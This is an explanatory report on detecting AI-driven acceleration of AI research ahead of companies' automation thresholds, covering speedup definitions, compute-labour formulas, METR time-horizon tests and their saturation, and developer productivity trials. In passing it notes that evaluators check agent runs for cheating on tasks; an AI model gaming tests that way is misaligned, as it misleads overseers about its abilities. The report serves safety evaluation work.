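# Detecting the acceleration of AI research by AI before an automation threshold is crossed

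## What it means for AI to speed up AI research, and what early detection requires

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the research and engineering that produces better AI models. It includes thinking up new training methods, writing the code to test them, collecting data, and keeping experiments running on large clusters of chips. The companies that build the most capable models now use those models for much of this work, so a better model can help produce the next one sooner. The computer scientist I. J. Good described an extreme version of this in 1964, when he wrote that the first machine smarter than a human would bring on an "intelligence explosion". Companies now have to decide whether a milder version has begun in their own research.

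Several AI companies have promised extra safeguards or reporting once AI automates or accelerates their research beyond a stated level, called an automation threshold. These promises are useful only to the extent that someone can tell when the threshold is approaching. Since 2023, companies and outside researchers have tried to measure how much AI speeds up AI R&D, using task tests, controlled trials, staff surveys, capability scores and counts of code. These methods measure different things, so a large number from one can be consistent with a small number from another.

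Early notice matters because safeguards take time to prepare, and acceleration shortens the time available. A company that wants tighter security around its models, or better monitoring of the AI agents that run its experiments, has to design, build and test these things. If this takes six months and progress doubles its pace, the models gain in those six months what they used to gain in a year. Acceleration may also be hard to see from outside. In *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) write that an enormous acceleration could go on in secret inside a company, with few visible effects until its products suddenly had a very large impact. Detection can't wait until AI runs the whole research process, because research could speed up substantially before then. METR (2026),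 a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, criticised the AI company Anthropic for overlooking this possibility in its February risk report. Notice may already have come late once. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold at the time.

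### From one task to a researcher's whole job

People use the word "speedup" for at least four quantities. Task speedup is how many times faster someone does a given task with AI than without it. Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI raises a researcher's useful output per hour worked, across the whole job. The pace of software progress is how fast a company finds better algorithms and training methods. The pace of progress, without qualification, is how fast the company's models gain capability, and an acceleration is a rise in that pace over an earlier baseline. Each of these contributes to the next, but a large multiple usually shrinks at each step.

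METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) is a recent example of a measurement on a single task. Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants one of two Anthropic models, the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what Opus 4.6 users achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8x. The comparison is with an older model rather than with work without AI, so this is not task speedup in the strict sense. The trial also covers only one task, which the experimenters chose in advance, so participants did not have to decide whether a faster script was worth having.

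Toner and colleagues separate the work of research engineers (writing code, fixing bugs, monitoring experiments, building datasets) from that of research scientists (forming hypotheses, designing experiments, interpreting unexpected results, deciding which ideas deserve computing power). When the workshop met in July 2025, AI seemed to help most with engineering, especially coding. One machine learning researcher there said that on well-chosen tasks a model could do in 30 minutes what would have taken hours.

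Speeding up one part of a job speeds up the whole job by less. Suppose researchers spend half their time on code, and AI makes them four times as fast at it but no faster at anything else. The same mix of work then takes 0.5/4 + 0.5 = 0.625 of the time it used to, an uplift of 1.6x. Even if coding took no time, the uplift would be only 2x.

Researchers can do somewhat better by changing their mix of code and other work. When code takes little effort to write, they can try three versions of an experiment instead of thinking hard about which one to write. In a July 2026 METR note that infers researcher uplift from the amount of code written at Anthropic, Thomas Kwa models this with a Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard formula from economics. Output is the product of code and non-code work, each raised to the power of its original share of working time. If coding's share was one half,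 which Kwa calls roughly the median of what people find reasonable, four times the code gives 4^0.5 = 2x the research output.

That calculation assumes that the extra work is worth doing. In a survey of AI use, METR (2026) distinguished gains in speed from gains in value, because people take on extra tasks that would not have been worth their time without AI. Counting those tasks at full value overstates the speedup. The calculation can also understate the gain when AI helps with higher-value work in ways that hours saved do not capture.

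Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, uses a thought experiment to define uplift over the whole job. A company can make all its employees work X times faster at everything, including meetings and thinking, but only if they give up AI. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (Mythos is an Anthropic model of April 2026), Greenblatt uses the term "serial labour acceleration" for the value of X at which the company would be indifferent between the speedup and keeping AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compares a 10x uplift to a time warp in which researchers live through ten days for every day outside. Hiring ten times as many people would be worth much less, because they would have to coordinate. A company where AI does 90% of the work could also have an uplift far below 10x, because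 people may spend much of their time explaining to the AI what to do.

### From researchers to the pace of progress

Faster researchers still need experiment compute, the computing power for testing research ideas. Tadepalli (2026) writes in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that researchers cannot tell their good ideas from their bad ones without it, and that it is useful only when researchers have experiments worth running. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five researchers at AI companies to imagine every employee replaced by 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human. The main conclusion was that compute for experiments would probably still be a bottleneck despite the 900-fold increase in labour.

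Greenblatt offers a rule of thumb for combining the two:

research speedup = (labour multiple)^0.55 × (compute multiple)^0.45

The labour multiple is researcher uplift in the thought experiment's sense. The exponents add up to one, so if researchers work twice as fast and have twice the experiment compute, research goes twice as fast. If compute stays fixed, doubling labour multiplies research speed by 2^0.55, or about 1.46, and doubling research speed takes 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5, times the labour.

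AI models improve because companies find better algorithms and train each generation with more computing power, and AI that helps researchers does not directly add to the computing power. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) combines both sources of progress into "effective compute", which measures how much more compute the developers of an older model would have needed to match a newer one with the algorithms they had at the time. For example, doubling the training compute and halving the compute that the algorithms need for the same result gives a fourfold gain. Because the two factors multiply, their growth rates add. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of progress to algorithms and one third to larger training runs, so a research speedup of 1.46x raises the overall pace to 2/3 × 1.46 + 1/3, or about 1.3x.

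In this example, AI that makes coding four times as fast doubles researchers' productivity, makes software progress about one and a half times as fast, and speeds up the models' overall improvement by less than a third. These figures are consistent with each other. Under the same assumptions, doubling the overall pace would require an uplift of about 5.3x.

The exponents are assumptions, and they matter a great deal. Greenblatt considers 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for compute somewhat plausible, and also the reverse. The table shows what each choice implies, with experiment compute fixed and the same split between algorithms and training compute.

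| Labour exponent | Research speed from 2x labour | Labour needed for 2x research speed | Labour needed for 2x overall pace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 1.62x | 2.7x | 3.7x |
| 0.55 | 1.46x | 3.5x | 5.3x |
| 0.3 | 1.23x | 10x | 21x |

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats algorithmic progress as a function of experiment compute alone, partly because this is plausible and partly because it keeps the model simple. This in effect sets the labour exponent to zero, so researcher uplift of any size would not speed up algorithmic progress in the model.

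The form of the formula is also open to dispute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) adds a parameter, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily labour can stand in for compute. Greenblatt's rule corresponds to a value of 1. Below 1, a shortage of either input becomes increasingly hard to make up with the other. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through a case slightly below 1, in which unlimited labour with fixed compute would speed up software progress by at most about 30-fold. For early detection, this dispute probably matters less than the one about exponents, because Forethought's case and Greenblatt's rule diverge only after uplift has become very large. With equal weights on labour and compute, doubling labour speeds up progress 1.40x in Forethought's case and 1.41x under Greenblatt's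 rule.

### Early signs, late signs and three questions

A leading indicator changes before the pace of progress does, early enough to act on, while a lagging indicator changes only afterward. Capability scores almost inevitably lag because researchers must first save time, test more ideas, and put the successful ones into a training run before there is a finished model to benchmark. It also takes several models to tell a steeper trend from one unusually good release.

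The shrinkage along the chain helps somewhat with early detection. With Greenblatt's constants, uplift has to pass 5x before the overall pace doubles, so a reliable measure of uplift would move a lot while capability scores had moved only a little. But a measure can move early and still be a poor warning. Use of AI agents may soar because they have become cheap, or because staff give them work of little value. And a leading indicator that a company collects every week becomes a lagging one for everyone else if the company publishes it half a year later.

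OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts the company's own measures into inputs (such as how much staff use agents and where researchers spend their time), process (research activity and researchers' views of AI) and outputs. This order is sensible but does not quite separate early signs from late ones. The outputs include both lines of code, which can grow as soon as staff take up coding agents, and OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model and so can only be updated when there are new models to score.

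Whatever the measure, detection requires establishing separately whether the pace of research has changed, whether AI is the cause, and whether the pace will soon pass the threshold.

Researchers can detect a change in the pace of AI progress without knowing why the models are improving. To do so, they need a baseline period and a scale on which a given gain means roughly the same for strong models as for weak ones.

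The cause of an acceleration is harder to establish, because other inputs grow too. Kwa estimates that compute triples every year, which under Greenblatt's rule multiplies effective research input by about 1.6 a year even without help from AI. AI-attributable acceleration is the part that comes from AI doing research work, rather than from more compute, more staff or new training methods. Anthropic's threshold depends on this distinction, because it requires both a doubled pace and a plausible link to AI. But the causes are hard to separate because, as Tadepalli points out, when AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments. Someone then has to decide whether the resulting progress counts as AI's contribution.

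The uncertain exponents matter most when forecasting whether the pace will soon pass the threshold. If a company knew its researcher uplift was exactly 3x and the labour exponent were 0.7, a rise to 3.7x would double its overall pace, and the next model might be enough. If the exponent were 0.3, it would need 21x. Forecasters also have to allow for ideas getting harder to find, which Greenblatt's rule leaves out. As Cotra explains, faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so uplift has to keep growing to hold the new pace, and a one-time jump in uplift could produce an acceleration that fades.

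More data may not settle such questions. Toner and colleagues describe a workshop where experts disagreed about how AI R&D works, and they warn that new evidence may therefore not bring the experts to agree. METR had a similar difficulty despite having far better access. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its evaluators saw internal data that Anthropic kept out of the public version, and much of that data had more than one plausible interpretation.

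## 2023 to early 2026: task tests as the first warning signal

The first attempts at early detection tested the models rather than how companies used them. AI developers had identified automated research as a capability to watch because it could compress years of progress into months, as METR explains in its pilot forecasting study. *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), a report for the research group Epoch AI, cites 2023 documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and a group led by Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind that discuss including AI R&D capabilities in company policies. By August 2024 evaluators had several test suites. MLAgentBench had 13 machine learning tasks, and METR's suite included a few harder ones, such as replicating a paper.

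Task tests can give early warning because a model has to be able to do a piece of research work before a company can hand that work over. A test can detect the ability before the handover, and well before any hours saved lead to better models. A company can also run the same test on every new model before release, without knowing how productive its researchers used to be.

A model that fails at simple research tasks almost certainly can't replace researchers, but a company whose model passes has learned only that one obstacle is gone. If the threshold concerns acceleration, even failure is weak evidence that the model hasn't crossed it, because a model can make people faster without finishing any task alone.

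### RE-Bench and the Epoch AI interviews

METR published RE-Bench, a test of research engineering, in November 2024. It had seven open-ended tasks, such as making a fine-tuning script run faster, and METR compared AI agents with 61 human experts who made 71 attempts of eight hours each. With two hours per task, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. But the experts gained more from extra time. With eight hours they came out narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent.

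That ranking no longer holds. METR made RE-Bench part of a larger suite, and by February 2026 the best model could solve most of the suite's longest tasks at least occasionally. Models soon made progress on harder tests too. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, cites company results in which the model completed two of three AI R&D tasks that would take an expert more than 40 hours.

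Owen had asked eight AI researchers and engineers what it would mean for a model to pass such tests. He showed them two examples. In the first, an agent replaces a model's attention mechanism (the part that relates words in a text to each other) with a "sparse" version that needs less compute, then fine-tunes and evaluates the result. In the second, an agent finds a timing error in code that runs on graphics chips. Five of the eight thought that an agent able to carry out well-defined experiments would significantly accelerate AI R&D, and six thought the same of an agent that could debug. One participant, who had spent at least a month implementing variants of sparse attention, expected the first agent to automate 60% of their time. Another expected it to save hours or days on a project lasting several months.

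Even if the optimists are right and AI takes over 60% of a researcher's hours, researcher uplift is only 2.5x, which by Greenblatt's rule raises the overall pace of progress to about 1.4x. A model could therefore pass both tests while its developer remained well short of doubled progress. This is useful because a warning signal should go off early, but it also means that the company needs another measure for the period between the passed test and the threshold.

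The sceptics mostly doubted that agents would be useful. The two participants most pessimistic about automation also expected little acceleration from an agent that passed. One of them argued that researchers doing something new keep track of the decisions in it by writing the code themselves, and need that knowledge when something goes wrong. Another participant said it would be hard to trust an agent's report that a new architecture had failed, because the idea might be bad or the agent might have made a mistake.

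Three participants worried that tests of autonomous agents would miss progress in assistive tools. When asked how they would design an evaluation, five suggested measuring how much AI raises researchers' productivity. Owen suggested using both approaches, with agent tests mainly for detecting an extreme outcome in which AI quickly automates much of the work.

### How evaluators compute a time horizon

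A score on a particular set of tasks does not show how much longer or harder the work could get before the model failed. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) therefore placed models on a scale of human working time. A model's 50% time horizon is the time people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The paper combined RE-Bench with HCAST, another METR suite, and 66 short new tasks, for a range of one second to 16 hours.

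METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure. METR pays skilled people, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from quality checks. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and looks for runs in which the agent cheated. Finally it fits a logistic curve to the results, which one can write as

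probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the probability is one half. Suppose h is two hours and β is 1. The model then succeeds on a third of four-hour tasks and a fifth of eight-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon is only 30 minutes.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can work unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. An agent also doesn't have an even chance of success on every task at its horizon. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

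Kwa and colleagues put the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that time horizons have doubled every seven months since 2019, possibly speeding up to every four months in 2024. Later data supported the faster trend. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025), Greenblatt estimated a doubling time of about 135 days for 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically.

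METR updated its chart in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year, compared with 3.3-fold if it doubled every seven months.

### Why the estimates became imprecise

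The measurements became less precise as the models improved. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra reports that METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is more than 12 times the lower, or over three and a half doublings. Even at one doubling every four months, the interval covers more than a year of progress.

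To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, an evaluator needs both shorter and longer tasks, including many that the model fails. The suite had only 19 software tasks with estimated lengths above eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. METR also had to estimate the human time more often for the long tasks.

Mythos Preview exceeded the range the suite could measure. In May, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version at 16 hours or more and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* extrapolated from Opus 4.6 and estimated 87 hours. Both figures could be right, and the suite could not reliably test the higher one.

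Another problem is that errors in the task lengths flatten the fitted curve. For a model that succeeds on most of the tasks, a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length, which overestimates the horizon. In a March note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) guessed that correcting for this might cut the 50% horizons of the best models by around 30%, but could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

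METR's time horizon trend is more robust than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by a blogger writing as ErnestScribbler, carries the uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks through the whole calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons shifted by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times had a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people. METR may also have had more skilled people attempt the harder tasks, which could bias the trend, and this can't be tested with the public data.

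A steady doubling time also doesn't necessarily mean that every doubling is an equally large step. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

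If we count back from o3's 110 minutes at four months per doubling, the best models would have passed 30 minutes around autumn 2024. Some of the apparent speedup in 2024 may therefore reflect an easier part of the scale rather than faster progress. Fithian finds the relation close to linear above 30 minutes, so the fast growth since then needs another explanation.

### From test tasks to the work of a company

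METR's tasks are self-contained, and most have success criteria that a program can check. These choices make the comparison between people and AI fair, but they also remove much of what slows research inside a company.

METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when their work is scored as a whole instead of by an automatic check. The November 2026 update included tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes one in which models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, is easiest to apply where a computer can check the answer, so training tends to improve models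 most at the work that is easiest to test.

Test tasks also leave out tacit knowledge. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours, since someone who already knew the project might be much quicker. One of Owen's participants said that much of their work was dealing with problems in large computing clusters and would never appear in a research paper. An agent that knows only what is written down would be at a disadvantage in that kind of work.

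Some direct evidence points the same way. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees, not even the two that scored highest on its capabilities index.

Task tests also don't measure the wait for compute, which may determine how much a capable agent speeds up progress. In a test, the agent has the computing power its task needs from the start, whereas in a company the agent and its experiments compete with other work for chips. Three of Owen's participants thought this could hold back automation even with capable models, since companies might prefer to use spare compute for experiments and larger training runs rather than for expensive agents.

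Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates the gap using data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, the horizons inferred from benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is rough because he converts scores on a general capabilities index into horizons instead of using measured ones, and because the tasks differ.

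The tests would still be useful as a warning if the gap were constant. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at 3.6 months per doubling, real work would reach a given horizon about 18 months after the tests did, and a company could plan for that delay. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend would predict. If that is right, the delay is getting longer, and adding a fixed number of months to test results won't give reliable dates for real work.

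Horizons also vary widely between kinds of work. In a January note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) reports that they are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software and research tasks, partly because models perceive images poorly. They can also be much longer for very precisely specified projects, such as writing a web browser or a C compiler. Cotra points out that agents have done work on such projects that would take people weeks or months. She thinks their horizons on these tasks were already above 100 hours in early 2026, when METR's estimate for the best model was 12 hours. A company's research includes some work of each kind, so its overall speedup depends on the mix, which no single horizon captures.

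### Saturation and the loss of an upper limit

A test is saturated when models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. This happens to most AI benchmarks, and researchers usually respond by writing harder ones. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a broad exam whose lead author later co-wrote the much harder Humanity's Last Exam. The best score on the newer exam rose from 13.4% at its release in early 2025 to 44.7% by April 2026.

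Saturation is a more serious problem for judging a safety threshold than for comparing products. While a model still fails many tasks, the results put an upper limit on what it can do, and a company can use that limit to argue that the model is some way below the threshold. Once the model passes nearly every task, the results give only a lower limit. A time horizon of "at least 16 hours" could mean 17 hours or 200. Such a result doesn't show that the model has crossed any threshold, but the company can no longer use the test to show that it hasn't.

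Evaluators tend to run out of tests as a model approaches an automation threshold, because the threshold concerns work at least as hard as the hardest tests they can afford to build. Longer tests are expensive. Having two people attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks takes 3,200 hours of specialist time, plus the time needed to check the tasks and the agents' runs. The models' time horizon also doubles every few months, so a new suite may soon be too easy.

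Longer tasks may not solve the problem even if someone pays for them. Cotra observes that a one-hour debugging job is nearly impossible to divide among several people, while a month-long project often benefits from division. If most long projects are collections of shorter ones, agents with an 80-hour horizon might make progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing others. She doubts that this will fully work, because people on large projects benefit from an understanding of the whole that documents don't capture. But if it works even fairly well, moving from week-long tasks to year-long ones could require much less improvement than the difference in hours implies, and the scale would provide little warning.

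Forecasters have had trouble with this range too. In January 2026 Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. In March, after the result for Opus 4.6, she raised her guess to more than 100 hours and wondered whether METR could build tasks hard enough to check it. Faisal reports a horizon of one working week for GPT-6 Astra, which is near the top of Cotra's January range and well below her March guess, though stronger models have come out since.

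METR extended its suite in 2026, adding more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take humans much longer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's evidence from public models in November, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". By then, companies had begun to rely on staff surveys and on merged capability scores where the old tests had saturated.

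### Whether the tests moved early enough

Defenders of task tests can point out that the tests showed a speedup first. METR published signs of a faster trend in March 2025, and Greenblatt's estimate of 135 days followed in August. METR later assessed Anthropic and found that its capability progress had roughly doubled in pace after October 2025, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). On these dates, anyone following time horizons had at least seven months' notice that something was speeding up.

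This is a reasonable defence of the tests as a sign of growing capability, but a weaker one of the tests as a sign that AI is accelerating research. METR's baseline for Anthropic runs from March 2024 to October 2025, so it already includes the faster growth in time horizons. The acceleration at Anthropic came on top of that growth and may have had a different cause. Greenblatt had seen reasons to expect very fast progress in 2025 from much larger reinforcement learning runs, which don't require AI to help with the research.

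METR also published slowly at an important moment. Each evaluation takes it at least one to two weeks and often involves restarts, and it does not promise to cover every model. It added no time horizons to its public page between 8 May and early September 2026, and Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were among the models without one.

The larger problem is that nobody knew in advance which horizon should trigger preparations. A company that had chosen one working day would have acted in February 2026, based on the central estimate for Opus 4.6. This was about nine months before METR published its assessment of Anthropic, but some months after the faster pace had begun by METR's dating. GPT-5 would have met a two-hour threshold in August 2025, in time to prepare, but a company would have had no better reason to choose two hours than one working day.

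## 2025 to early 2026: controlled trials that found a slowdown and then broke down

Task tests measure what a model can do on its own, but to estimate researcher uplift, a company needs to know whether people work faster when they use the model. A randomised controlled trial measures this more directly. Experimenters randomly assign each task to be done with or without AI, so that the two groups of tasks should be about equally hard, and then compare how long they take.

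METR ran a controlled trial from February to June 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reported that AI had made experienced programmers slower. In August METR began a larger trial with newer tools, but six months later it announced that it could not trust the results.

### METR's first trial

METR recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to open-source projects. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had over a million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour for ordinary work on these projects, such as fixing bugs and adding features.

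Each developer wrote a list of tasks, breaking up any that would take more than two hours, and predicted how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers could choose their tools or use none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

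The order of these steps matters because a task that the developer has defined in advance is harder to inflate than a count of lines or changes. AI can make code longer without making it better, and developers can split one change into several, so these counts may rise when productivity hasn't. Some developers did still add extras to their tasks when they had AI.

The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval that METR (2026) gives as 2% to 39%. The estimate comes from fitting the equation

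log T = α + β·A + δ·log F

where T is the time a task took, A is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, and F is the developer's own forecast of the time without AI. The coefficient β gives the effect of allowing AI on tasks with the same forecast. A plain comparison of average times shows a 34% slowdown, but chance had put slightly harder tasks in the AI group, and the forecasts correct for this. Expressed as a task speedup, 19% more time is 0.84x.

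The slowdown contradicted the forecasts that Becker and colleagues collected. On average, 34 economists predicted that AI would cut completion times by 39%, and 54 machine learning experts predicted 38%. The developers themselves predicted a 24% cut. After finishing their tasks, they still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time, a gap of 39 percentage points between their estimate and METR's measurement.

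The developers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times (about 0.6 both with AI and without), so they could tell which tasks would take longer, but they misjudged how AI affected their speed. A company that relied on their impressions would have recorded a task speedup of about 1.3x from their forecasts before the work and 1.25x from their estimates after it.

It isn't clear how far this gap extends to other people and tools. When METR reviewed the evidence for its 2026 survey of AI use, it knew of no other study with both self-reported and measured speedups for the same work.

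### Why AI slowed these developers down

Becker and colleagues labelled screen recordings to see how developers spent their time. When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. The share of time with no visible activity on the screen also rose somewhat.

The researchers then examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. One was the developers' over-optimism. They were free to stop using the AI when it wasn't helping, but had no reason to if they thought it was saving them time. The developers also knew their projects very well, and AI slowed them down more on the kinds of task they had done before. The projects were large and complicated, which made the AI more likely to change the wrong thing. Developers also accepted fewer than 44% of its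 suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. Finally, the AI lacked knowledge that nobody had written down. One developer described a line of code that had to stay because of an odd case of backward compatibility, which the model had no way of knowing.

These explanations fit together. A developer who already knows what to change has little to gain from a tool that lacks that context, and loses time explaining the change and checking the result. But the evidence for each comes from interviews and small subsets of the data, and Becker and colleagues call it speculative.

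The researchers found evidence against several mundane explanations for the slowdown. Developers mostly used models that were leading at the time. They rarely used AI when it was forbidden, with three cases in 54 recordings. Errors in reported times don't seem to explain the result either, because the slowdown was 25% when the researchers timed tasks from the recordings and 24% when they used the developers' reports on the same tasks.

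The most contested explanation for the slowdown is the developers' inexperience with Cursor. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that 56% of them had never used it, and suggested that the trial mainly measured how much learning it slowed them down. The one developer recorded as having more than 50 hours with Cursor worked faster with AI. Nate Rush, a co-author of the trial, replied that earlier studies had found speedups among developers with no more experience of their tools, and that forecasters who knew how experienced the participants were had still predicted large gains.

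The data support Rush, though not decisively. The slowdown did not shrink over the first 50 hours of use. After publication, a second developer told METR that they had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. Including this developer's tasks reduces the apparent speedup among experienced users from about 25% to roughly zero. With only two such developers, the trial provides little evidence about skills that take hundreds of hours to learn.

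Some of the lost time could probably have been avoided easily. A participant writes in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that they used to look at social media while a prompt was running and stay there long after it finished, though less so during the trial. They later found that Cursor could ring a bell when it was done. They also used to lose time repeatedly correcting the same small violations of coding style, which standing instructions to the model could largely have prevented. If such habits matter, developers could become faster with AI without any improvement in the models.

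METR warned against generalising from the trial to other developers or later models. It had preliminary evidence that agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution to these projects' tasks unaided, though they left out tests and documentation. The blog post *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* estimates what repeat trials might find if the effect of AI varied between studies as much as effects in medicine and economics do. Plausible results range from tasks taking 55% less time to 193% more, and the probability of a slowdown is between 66% and 79%. The trial is therefore decent evidence that AI did not help these developers on these tasks, but much weaker evidence about programmers in general.

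### Why other trials found gains

Earlier experiments had found large benefits. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues asked programmers to write a simple web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible. Those with GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as the user types, were 56% faster.

This task was close to ideal for AI. Everyone started from scratch, so nobody had years of knowledge that the tool lacked. Writing a web server is also a standard exercise, so the model's training data probably included many examples. The programmers could see the tests their code had to pass, whereas METR's participants had to satisfy reviewers whose standards were high and sometimes unwritten.

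Cui and colleagues also found gains in real jobs. In three field experiments, professional developers with an AI coding tool produced 26% more output than those without one. Becker and colleagues class these developers as experienced and familiar with their code, so familiarity alone can't explain why the results differ. The measure of output may explain part of the difference, because Cui and colleagues counted pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code), and a developer can raise that number by making each change smaller.

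Both experiments used weaker models than METR's trial did, so better models do not explain the gains. A plot of the headline results by date would have shown AI going from a 56% benefit in 2023 to a slowdown in 2025, even though the models were improving quickly. To track acceleration, experimenters would have to repeat the same trial with similar people and tasks, which METR tried to do.

### The follow-up loses its control group

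For the second trial, METR kept 10 of the original developers and recruited 47 new ones from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. METR cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50 but otherwise kept the design much the same. The data cover more than 800 tasks.

During 2025 many open-source developers began to use agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which can work through a task while the developer does something else. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that this led more developers to decline to take part in the trial, because they did not want to do half their work without AI. The trial therefore lost some of the developers who expected the most from AI.

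Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part told METR that they had left some tasks off their lists because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take them 20. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Some developers also didn't finish some tasks after the coin flip ruled out AI, and one finished none of their no-AI tasks.

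Agents also made the remaining data harder to interpret. A developer who starts an agent, works on something unrelated and comes back an hour later has no obvious way to say how long the first task took. If they report the whole hour, the trial doesn't measure the benefit of doing two things at once.

METR published the estimates anyway. The table also converts them into task speedups, where 1x means that AI made no difference.

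| Trial and group | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval | Task speedup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2025, all 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84x (0.72x to 0.98x) |
| Follow-up, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22x (0.92x to 1.61x) |
| Follow-up, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04x (0.92x to 1.18x) |

Both intervals for the follow-up include zero effect. METR still thought it likely, mostly based on what participants told it, that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. It also thought the raw estimates were probably too low, because the people and tasks missing from the study were the ones AI was expected to help most.

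A few missing tasks can greatly change the measured speedup. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine take two hours each by hand and 1.9 hours with AI, and the tenth takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. All ten take 38 hours without AI and 19.1 with it, a speedup of 2x. If the developer withholds the tenth task, the speedup on the rest is 1.05x. METR's equation averages proportional changes rather than adding up hours, so it would give about 1.3x for all ten tasks, but still 1.05x without the tenth.

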